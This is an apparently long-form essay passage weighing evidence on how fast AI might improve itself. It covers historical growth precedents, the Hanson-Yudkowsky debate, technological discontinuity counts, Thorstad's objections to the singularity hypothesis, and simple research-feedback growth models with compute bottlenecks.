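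Whether sustained acceleration really is extraordinary depends on how often it has happened, and that depends on which past cases we count.

### Population and world output

Thorstad's main example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population figures since the birth of Jesus, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, apparently as a joke, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the prediction, and had fallen by half by 2020. Thorstad concludes that a defender of rapid takeoff has to show that AI is improving at an accelerating rate now, and also that this will continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

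The history of human population growth helps skeptics of the singularity hypothesis less than it seems to. Roodman puts the population in 10,000 BCE at 4 million, so by 1975 it had grown a thousandfold, and it was growing far faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. The singularity hypothesis requires a rise of about that size. This one took twelve thousand years, so it isn't a precedent for a rapid takeoff, but it suggests that accelerating growth can multiply a quantity many times over before it stops. Knowing that growth must stop eventually doesn't tell us whether AI will be far beyond us by then.

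The usual reply to Thorstad is about economic output. If output grew exponentially, it would always take the same time to double. *Hyperbolic growth*, by Christiano, lists the doubling times since the year 0 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last doubling ending in 1975. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Even allowing for random shocks such as plagues and depressions, the model makes an eventual rise to infinity practically certain, with 2047 as the median date. His later technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), gives the same year. Roodman thinks the model must break down before output becomes infinite, but that it points to an unstable future in which output might spike or collapse.

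Roodman also explains why growth would accelerate. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from two to six and output grows ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold. Economic models usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on it.

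If this is right, a forecast of acceleration extends an old pattern, and it would be odd to call it extraordinary. But the pattern has not held recently. The last two doublings on Christiano's list took 20 years and then more than 20. The curve that Roodman projects to 2047 implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% now, while the world economy actually grows at about 3%. When Roodman used the model to predict each period from earlier data alone, growth turned out to be surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and surprisingly slow since 1990.

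In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He found that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. One commenter accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still preferred continuous acceleration because a model with several separate growth rates needs more adjustable parameters and fits the data badly after 1500, when the records are best. The blog Cold Takes relies on this history in arguing that ours may be the most important century. Its post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit with acceleration "reasonable (though ambiguous)", which seems about right.

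Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration of growth and its recent steadiness by the demographic transition, the change to smaller families as countries get richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer families had fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. If money can buy AI workers who do what people do, this feedback loop could restart. This is probably the best reason to think that ancient growth rates are relevant to AI. But it's an argument about how growth works, and without it, the last fifty years would be at least as good a guide as the previous ten thousand.

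In a note, Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis, which is his target, from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Economic output could explode without any machine becoming a thousand times as intelligent as a person. So Roodman's history makes an economic explosion less surprising but leaves Thorstad's low prior for the singularity hypothesis mostly unchanged. That low prior doesn't automatically apply to weaker forecasts of rapid takeoff.

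### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks about which past cases to count. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republishes their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

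Hanson took his cases from economic history. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) had described world output since two million BC as three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The changes between them were few and came with little warning. He reasoned from these changes, and from the earlier arrivals of animal brains and humans, that another transition was perhaps already due and would be well overdue within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. This forecast is more extreme than almost any economist would make, although Hanson is often remembered as the sceptic in this debate.

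Hanson was sceptical that one team could take over. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built early versions of much of modern computing, and in 1968 showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he then lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that rivals can now copy one another much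 more easily than the earliest forms of life could, so the leader in a new technology gains less of an advantage.

Hanson's best argument is the case of Engelbart's laboratory, because people there actually tried to use better tools to build still better ones, and his explanation for why they failed could apply to AI. But people did all the designing in the laboratory, and better tools didn't make them any cleverer. Yudkowsky thought this was the important difference. An AI that improves its own ability to design is more like the evolution of brains than like a firm with good software.

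Hanson's economic series is also very short. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half. To keep his overall probability of a single AI's sudden rise below 1%, he would then have to put it below 4% even if the series breaks (or below 2%, if the chance of a break is a half). So most of his confidence has to come from his views about how innovations spread, since he was much less confident in the growth series.

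Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. Where we understand every part precisely, as with a moon rocket, we can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. Where we have many similar past cases and people tend to be over-optimistic, we should rely on those cases. But where the underlying causes change, he thought that past cases only lead to arguments about which ones are similar, and that the best available method is a "weak inside view", which looks at the causes and draws rough conclusions only when the evidence strongly favors one side.

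His best example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips. The human engineers who produced that trend all thought at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress ought to speed up, whatever the earlier trend. It's hard to disagree with that. He made a similar point about the first molecule that could copy itself, since no one could have predicted life from the trends of the previous nine billion years.

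Yudkowsky's claim that progress ought to speed up is much weaker than his conclusion that a single AI would overtake everyone. He admitted that he couldn't say how much progress would speed up. Without knowing whether its speed would double or increase a thousandfold, he couldn't say whether a takeoff would last thirty years or three weeks, so it's difficult to see how he could reach that conclusion. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, which few other people had tested on other problems.

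A track record would help here, but Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a past case in which this kind of causal reasoning had conflicted with a trend. A reader offered some in the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, the post where Yudkowsky set out the method. The reader said that people who planned around computers improving faster or slower than Moore's law had failed, while those who simply followed the trend had succeeded. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that he had no systematic way to resolve such a disagreement. Yudkowsky could have answered that human engineers drove the trend in all of those cases, so they don't test what happens when the engineers change, but that would also mean there is no good test yet.

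### How often does technology jump?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts tried to get beyond anecdotes by counting sudden jumps in technological progress. The researchers gathered technologies that they or outside contributors suspected of having jumped. For each one, they found a measure with historical data, extended its earlier trend, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the advance came. For example, suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. That is a hundred years' progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it reached a hundred years, and "robust" if the new point looked clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

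*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas and reports that only ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity. Those events affected 32% of the trends. Nuclear weapons are the most striking example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and in 1945 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective. The other events include the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Penicillin and the printing press didn't make the list. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

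AI Impacts' results give two different starting odds. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, so the chance for any one measure over a decade is about 1%. But such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. The 1% figure fits the question of whether a given measure of AI will jump in the next ten years. If we assume that AI will pass from human level to far beyond it, and ask whether that stretch of progress will come in a jump, 14% is closer. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. It describes its rates as a loose upper bound.

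*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, avoids that problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. The yearly rate was again about 0.1%, but that average includes the long early histories of technologies such as printing and aviation. When the author left out printing and counted only years from 1750 onward, the rate of big discontinuities rose to about 1% a year. For AI, the author raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and admitted that the adjustment had no principled basis.

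One commenter thought the exercise was nearly useless, since almost anything can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. He asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. That's a good objection to using these rates to predict how much warning people will get. But the researchers did measure something definite, and Grace found jumps more common than she had expected.

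A bigger difficulty is that a takeoff can be rapid without any jump of this kind. AI Impacts measured jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they equaled, so something that already improves quickly must improve enormously to count. If an ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a thousand, and a hundred-year jump multiplies it by about a million trillion trillion. AI could therefore go from mediocre to superhuman in eighteen months without counting as a jump.

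The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend. But the size of warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. This is another example of the kind Thorstad collects.

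For takeoff, changes of pace may be more relevant than jumps. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, usually at the same time as a discontinuity. After a new type of superconductor appeared in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose about fourteen times as fast as before. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. But even allowing for the researchers having picked trends that looked promising, 15 out of 38 is far too many to call such changes "extraordinary".

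### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the evolutionary split between humans and chimpanzees. The two separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, and their brains are still alike in many ways. Yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI may go through something similar.

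In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replied that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and being slightly better at science does little for a chimpanzee's chances of either. Chimpanzees were therefore never selected for technological ability, and when human ancestors came under different pressures, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. AI companies, by contrast, test their systems for usefulness at every stage. If an easy change would make a system much more useful, somebody will probably find it early, and a slightly worse version will come first. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that, if Christiano is right, selecting for human-like success could produce an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that resembles us but is somewhat less capable. It also suggests that people may owe much of their success to language and shared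 knowledge, with individual intelligence mattering less.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised this reply. He says it holds only if evolution missed an easy route to culture and AI developers won't miss comparable routes to better AI. He gave the first condition about a 50% chance and the second about 30%.

Chimpanzees may lack culture because a little of it is of little use. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95% it survives about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. Small improvements in copying could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers might also overlook a simple improvement for a long time, then find it when they have a great deal of computing power to use with it. Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years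 after a critical book about them. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to an automatic training process that they don't fully understand.

If the two premises are independent, there is only a 15% chance that both are true, and one reader asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a fast takeoff. I think Ngo was right to be cautious, because if Christiano's reply fails, we are left with the original analogy, which was never conclusive. Another commenter defended the reply by comparing evolution to a physics student who turns to abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because they already know a lot of mathematics. The student's algebra seems to jump only because they had been working on something else, and their progress would have been smoother if they had wanted to learn algebra from the beginning. This is a good defence of Christiano's first point, but it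 doesn't answer the worry that developers might also be working on the wrong thing.

Even if the analogy with human evolution is sound, it's hard to derive a timetable from it. A few million years is quick for evolution, but nobody knows how to convert that into months of engineering. AI Impacts also observes that humans didn't become far more intelligent immediately after reaching their current level. People usually explain this by limits on brain size, which AI doesn't share. That may well be correct, but it's another argument about mechanism, and the history of our species can't confirm it.

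### Whose outside view?

The table lists the starting odds that each comparison suggests. Averaging them would be a mistake because they don't all apply to the same question.

| Past cases | Starting odds they suggest | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth that levelled off, such as world population (Thorstad) | Low for acceleration that continues indefinitely | How far growth goes before it stops |
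| World output since 10,000 BCE (Roodman) | An economic explosion is nearly certain, with a median date of 2047 | Slower growth since 1990, poor early data, and any measure of intelligence |
| Transitions between growth modes (Hanson) | Another is likely within a century and would take a few years at most | There are only three or four cases |
| Teams that improve their own tools, such as Engelbart's (Hanson) | Under 1% for one AI suddenly overpowering everyone | Tools that do the designing themselves |
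| 38 technological trends (AI Impacts) | About 0.1% a year for a large jump, or 14% of all progress | Rapid takeoffs without a jump |
| 50 technologies from a general list | About 8% for a large, robust jump at some point | One person made all the judgements |
| The evolution of humans (Yudkowsky) | Higher odds of a rapid takeoff, but no figure | What evolution selected for, and how to convert its timescale |

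Almost everyone in the table could claim to be taking the outside view. Roodman subtitled his 2026 paper "An outside view", and in it he treats the forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as the inside view. Many sceptics reverse the labels, treating steady growth as the outside view and explosive growth as a prediction from somebody's theory about AI. Both uses of the term are defensible, because Roodman looks at the last ten thousand years and the sceptics look at the last hundred and fifty.

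Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this before their long debate. After Hanson posted an outside view of the singularity in June 2008, Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which Plato insists that outside views always win. Plato says that death is obviously just like sleep, and concludes that our souls live on in the house of Hades. Hanson complained about the parable on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and would have preferred a plain argument. The parable's point is still sound, because Plato has plenty of data on sleep but his conclusion depends entirely on whether death resembles it.

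The outside view works well for kitchen renovations because there are thousands of them, and nobody seriously disputes which past projects are similar. With AI, the estimate depends mostly on which past cases are chosen. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will behave like an ordinary technology and a 30% chance that it will behave like a new growth mode. She puts the chance of rapid takeoff at 1% in the first case and 50% in the second. Her overall estimate is about 16%, and nearly all of it comes from the second case. If she cuts the 30% to 10%, her estimate falls to about 6%. Counting more examples within either class won't help her choose between those weights. To do that, she needs to know whether AI can do the work that drives its own improvement, and how much faster the research would then go.

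## What must an argument for rapid takeoff show?

Chalmers and Bostrom each tried to explain how AI could drive its own improvement, and Thorstad thinks neither explanation comes close to meeting the burden of proof. His objections are useful even to someone who disagrees with him, because they show which steps in the arguments need evidence.

### Two philosophical arguments

Chalmers relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. It can then build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and after 73 rounds intelligence has risen a thousandfold. The thesis doesn't specify how long each round takes, and if each takes a year, the thousandfold increase takes 73 years.

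Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the two differed relatively little in their ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that one comparison can't show that the relationship holds over many rounds, especially one from the very beginning of computing, when the easy improvements were still available. He adds that intelligence isn't the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. His most damaging point is that Turing's machines probably couldn't design anything. The thesis is about designers that build better designers, so the example doesn't include even one round of the process.

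Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He divides the problem into *optimisation power*, the amount of design effort weighted by its quality, and *recalcitrance*, the amount of effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

This is close to being true by definition, so the argument depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. Thorstad counts five. Three are that engineers might quickly simplify and improve the first computer copy of a human brain, that an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, and that it could run on more or faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three could happen, but sees no reason to think they would take an AI as far as superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might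 be enough, and that an AI whose general reasoning had become good enough might use it to improve itself. Thorstad says these merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis, which seems fair, because Bostrom doesn't say how likely either one is.

Bostrom also calculates how intelligence would grow if the capacity of AI has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. On that assumption, recalcitrance, the difficulty of gaining another unit of intelligence, is 1/I, where I is the intelligence already reached. Once the AI does its own design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to I. The growth rate, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is then proportional to I², so intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.

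Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that intelligence hasn't risen nearly as fast as hardware. The first correction matters less than it seems. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort grew only as about the fifth root of the improvement. Putting that into Bostrom's formula changes I² to roughly I^1.8, and intelligence still reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad's criticism of the calculation therefore depends almost entirely on his second point, about how intelligence relates to hardware.

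### Four obstacles

Thorstad thinks a defender of the singularity hypothesis has to overcome four obstacles, the first of which is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

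The second obstacle is bottlenecks. If a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can make almost instantaneous, and a tenth on a step that nobody can speed up, it will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks to limit AI research in the same way, because it depends on mines, factories and power stations as well as software.

If a step that can't be sped up takes a tenth of the time, progress can become at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues use ten times today's pace as their example of an intelligence explosion, so a bottleneck of this size would prevent the singularity that Thorstad criticises but still allow a rapid takeoff. If the step took half of the time, progress could only double in speed. A critic who relies on bottlenecks therefore needs to estimate how big they are.

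Physical limits are the third obstacle. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several places where growth might stop, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. He warns that progress could stall long before AI reaches the greatest possible intelligence. As with world population, the important question is how far growth goes before it stops. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism by philosophers, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that gains large enough to matter for safety could credibly come quickly.

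Thorstad's fourth obstacle is that performance rises more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

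Ord points out that a result like this can depend on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, from 1:1 to 10:1 to 100:1, and neither scale is the correct one.

Software also improves, and better software can make up for less computing power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher and used about a fifth of the computing power.

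Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that does rise exponentially. One candidate is the evaluator METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. It has risen at least exponentially in recent years. But Ord warns that it could rise to infinity merely because an AI had become perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. Thorstad seems right to ask for more than a rapidly rising number. The number also has to reflect the ability to do AI research, since further improvement depends on that ability.

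### Yudkowsky's fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky wrote his paper to turn arguments like these into something people could calculate. He asked how much extra thinking an AI would get from each improvement to its own thinking, and compared the answer to *k*, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium eventually produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. By analogy, he described three possibilities for AI: an intelligence "fizzle" (*k* below 1), "combustion" (*k* slightly above 1) and "explosion" (*k* far above 1).

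A fizzle would happen if results grew only logarithmically with effort. Each improvement would then lead to a smaller one, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to Hanson, who expected AI to speed up the world economy gradually. Yudkowsky himself expected an explosion because an AI, unlike a human inventor, could use its inventions to improve its own mind.

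He also listed cases in which more investment had led to very different patterns of growth, such as computer chess, chip manufacturing, scientific publishing and human evolution. He concluded that no single law of growth covers them all, so each side should write down its assumptions as curves relating effort to results, and say which curves don't fit the historical record. Somebody could then put the rival views into a shared model to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. He thought this might settle a few yes-or-no questions, but wouldn't predict the course of an intelligence explosion in detail.

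This is a good proposal, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would be hard to follow fairly. He already believed that AI would "go FOOM", and said that if a reasonable model showed otherwise, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it. He said he would try not to hold such a model to a higher standard than one that supported his view, and sceptics should make the same effort with models that show rapid takeoff.

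He also discussed the argument that something much cleverer than us might find ways to improve itself that we can't imagine. No model can test this, and he worried that an argument nobody could ever defeat would be "insensitive to reality". He said he meant his case to stand without that argument. It should, because otherwise no evidence could ever count against rapid takeoff.

### The simplest growth model

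Economists already had a model of the kind that Yudkowsky wanted, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, with each doubling of their number multiplying the pace by 2^λ. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a month. So the model already includes Thorstad's first obstacle.

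Suppose AI now does all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

where k is now just a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*, is greater than 1.

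Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, when software quality doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which makes progress 2.64 times as fast. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2.01. Overall, progress becomes 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next three take 0.76, 0.58 and 0.44. Infinitely many doublings take only about 4.2 units in total, at which point the model diverges, meaning that software quality reaches infinity.

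If λ is 0.80 instead, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, which isn't enough to offset the factor of 2.01. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 1.16 times as long as the last.

The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took 4.5 months. That figure is a recent estimate of how long it takes better software alone to make AI training twice as efficient.

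| λ (with β = 1.01) | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | About 18 months |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | The same | 45 months |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.16 times as long | Nearly 8 years |

These figures are calculated from the model and are not a forecast. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and stress that their results are illustrations. They also show that the dates are sensitive to how the initial doubling time is defined. The model diverges after 19.0 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but after 16.7 months if 4.5 months describes only the initial growth rate.

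A defender of rapid takeoff can use the model without claiming that software quality will become infinite. With λ = 1.40, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 8.5 doublings, when software quality is still only a few hundred times its original level. The defender has to argue that the equation holds for roughly that many doublings, but can accept that it fails later.

The diminishing returns that Thorstad cites don't by themselves show that progress will slow, because the workforce might grow faster than the difficulty. His main example, Moore's law, illustrates this. In this model, steady growth means that extra research has exactly offset the rising difficulty, and r is the logarithm of the improvement divided by the logarithm of the increase in effort. For a three-million-fold improvement and an eighteen-fold increase in effort, r is about 5. If better chips had supplied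 all of the extra research effort, progress would have accelerated. But that effort included spending on equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases.

Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth include diminishing returns, and he doesn't claim that diminishing returns settle the matter. He says only that defenders must give strong reasons to expect rapid growth anyway. The model doesn't provide those reasons, but it shows what defenders have to measure.

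### Objections to the model

The value λ = 1.40 is surprising, because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ord's version of the model assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress no longer accelerates. But someone who estimated both numbers from the same history would probably get a lower β too. If r stays at 1.39 while λ falls to 1, then β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last. The model still diverges because r is above 1, but it takes about 5.7 times the first doubling time instead of 4.2, because the difference between λ and β, which determines how sharply progress accelerates, is smaller.

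It also isn't clear what A should measure. If it measures how efficiently AI runs, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. If it measures how efficiently companies can train an AI of a given ability, then doubling A gives them better researchers, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that this is worth the same as having twice as many, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could overstate the value of better researchers, or understate it if a single genius can do what any number of mediocre researchers can't. Economists have also tested models like this only on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

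Finally, whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress accelerates or slows down, but not whether takeoff is rapid. Suppose that r is below 1, λ is 0.80, software quality is doubling every 4.5 months, and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. Progress becomes 6.3 times as fast, then gradually slows down. Before it returns to its old pace, software quality improves more than 6,000-fold in a little over two years, which would have taken nearly five years at the old pace. A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 has refuted self-sustaining acceleration, but still has to address this initial jump.

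### The time each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in software immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, AI researchers have to design, train and test a system before they can use it. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, and argues that most models neglect it.

The first nuclear reactor, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942, shows how much this time can matter. In Yudkowsky's account, k in Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each neutron would have been the same, but the reaction would have grown more than a thousand times as fast.

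In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the loop keeps getting shorter. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Ord proves that AI can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as a week, AI can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any fixed delay.

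Ord thinks the loop very likely has a minimum length. Some loops take only seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around an AI, but they affect only a small part of what makes it good at research. Designing a better way to train large models takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips can take decades. He therefore expects progress to speed up while the loop gets shorter, then hold a fast but steady rate once the loop reaches its minimum length, and finally level off.

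This makes the most extreme forecasts less plausible, but it isn't very reassuring. If each round doubles software quality, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten rounds, which is two and a half years at three months per round, or ten years at a year per round. Ord himself says that steady progress at ten times the human rate would bring many of the same dangers.

He also warns against reading too much into a short run of results. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but it wouldn't reach infinity in a finite time even if the pattern continued forever. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration. It recommends tracking the gains together with the time and resources each generation needs, and checking whether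 they carry over to other fields. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who took one point on a curve and assumed the rest. The same caution applies to sceptics, because a few disappointing rounds wouldn't show that progress had permanently slowed.

### Can better thinking replace computing power?

The growth model also leaves out *compute*, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. AI companies can copy AI researchers quickly, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. If a million AI researchers have to queue for the same computers, most of them may be of little use.

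Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a company uses four times as much compute per researcher, because either can largely replace the other. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 40% more. If σ is 0, it keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, because it needs the two in a fixed proportion. Labour and compute are called *substitutes* when σ is above 1 and *complements* when it is below 1.

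In AI research, thought and experiments would be substitutes if researchers could avoid most experiments by thinking carefully, for instance by working out which ideas are worth testing or designing small tests that predict the results of large ones. They would be complements if researchers had to test nearly every promising idea on a system close to the size of the largest ones.

Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI that can fully replace human researchers, hold the amount of compute fixed, and work out when software quality would grow explosively. There are three cases, given here in terms of λ and β, with γ (gamma) for the weight of compute in research:

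| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 |
| In between (σ exactly 1) | (1−γ)λ is greater than β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The first condition is the same as in the simple model. The second is harder to meet, because extra labour helps with only part of the work. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, it fails if compute's weight is above about 28%. Whitfill and Wu find the third fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without any help from AI.

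They then estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared compute per employee with wages and the cost of renting chips. Their first estimate was 2.58, a value at which labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee.

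Whitfill and Wu's second estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs almost perfect complements. For this estimate, they counted experiments instead of raw compute, and assumed that a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest AI systems. Each unit of compute had become cheaper, but those systems had grown so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier had risen faster than wages. On this measure, the companies hadn't replaced expensive experiments with cheaper staff.

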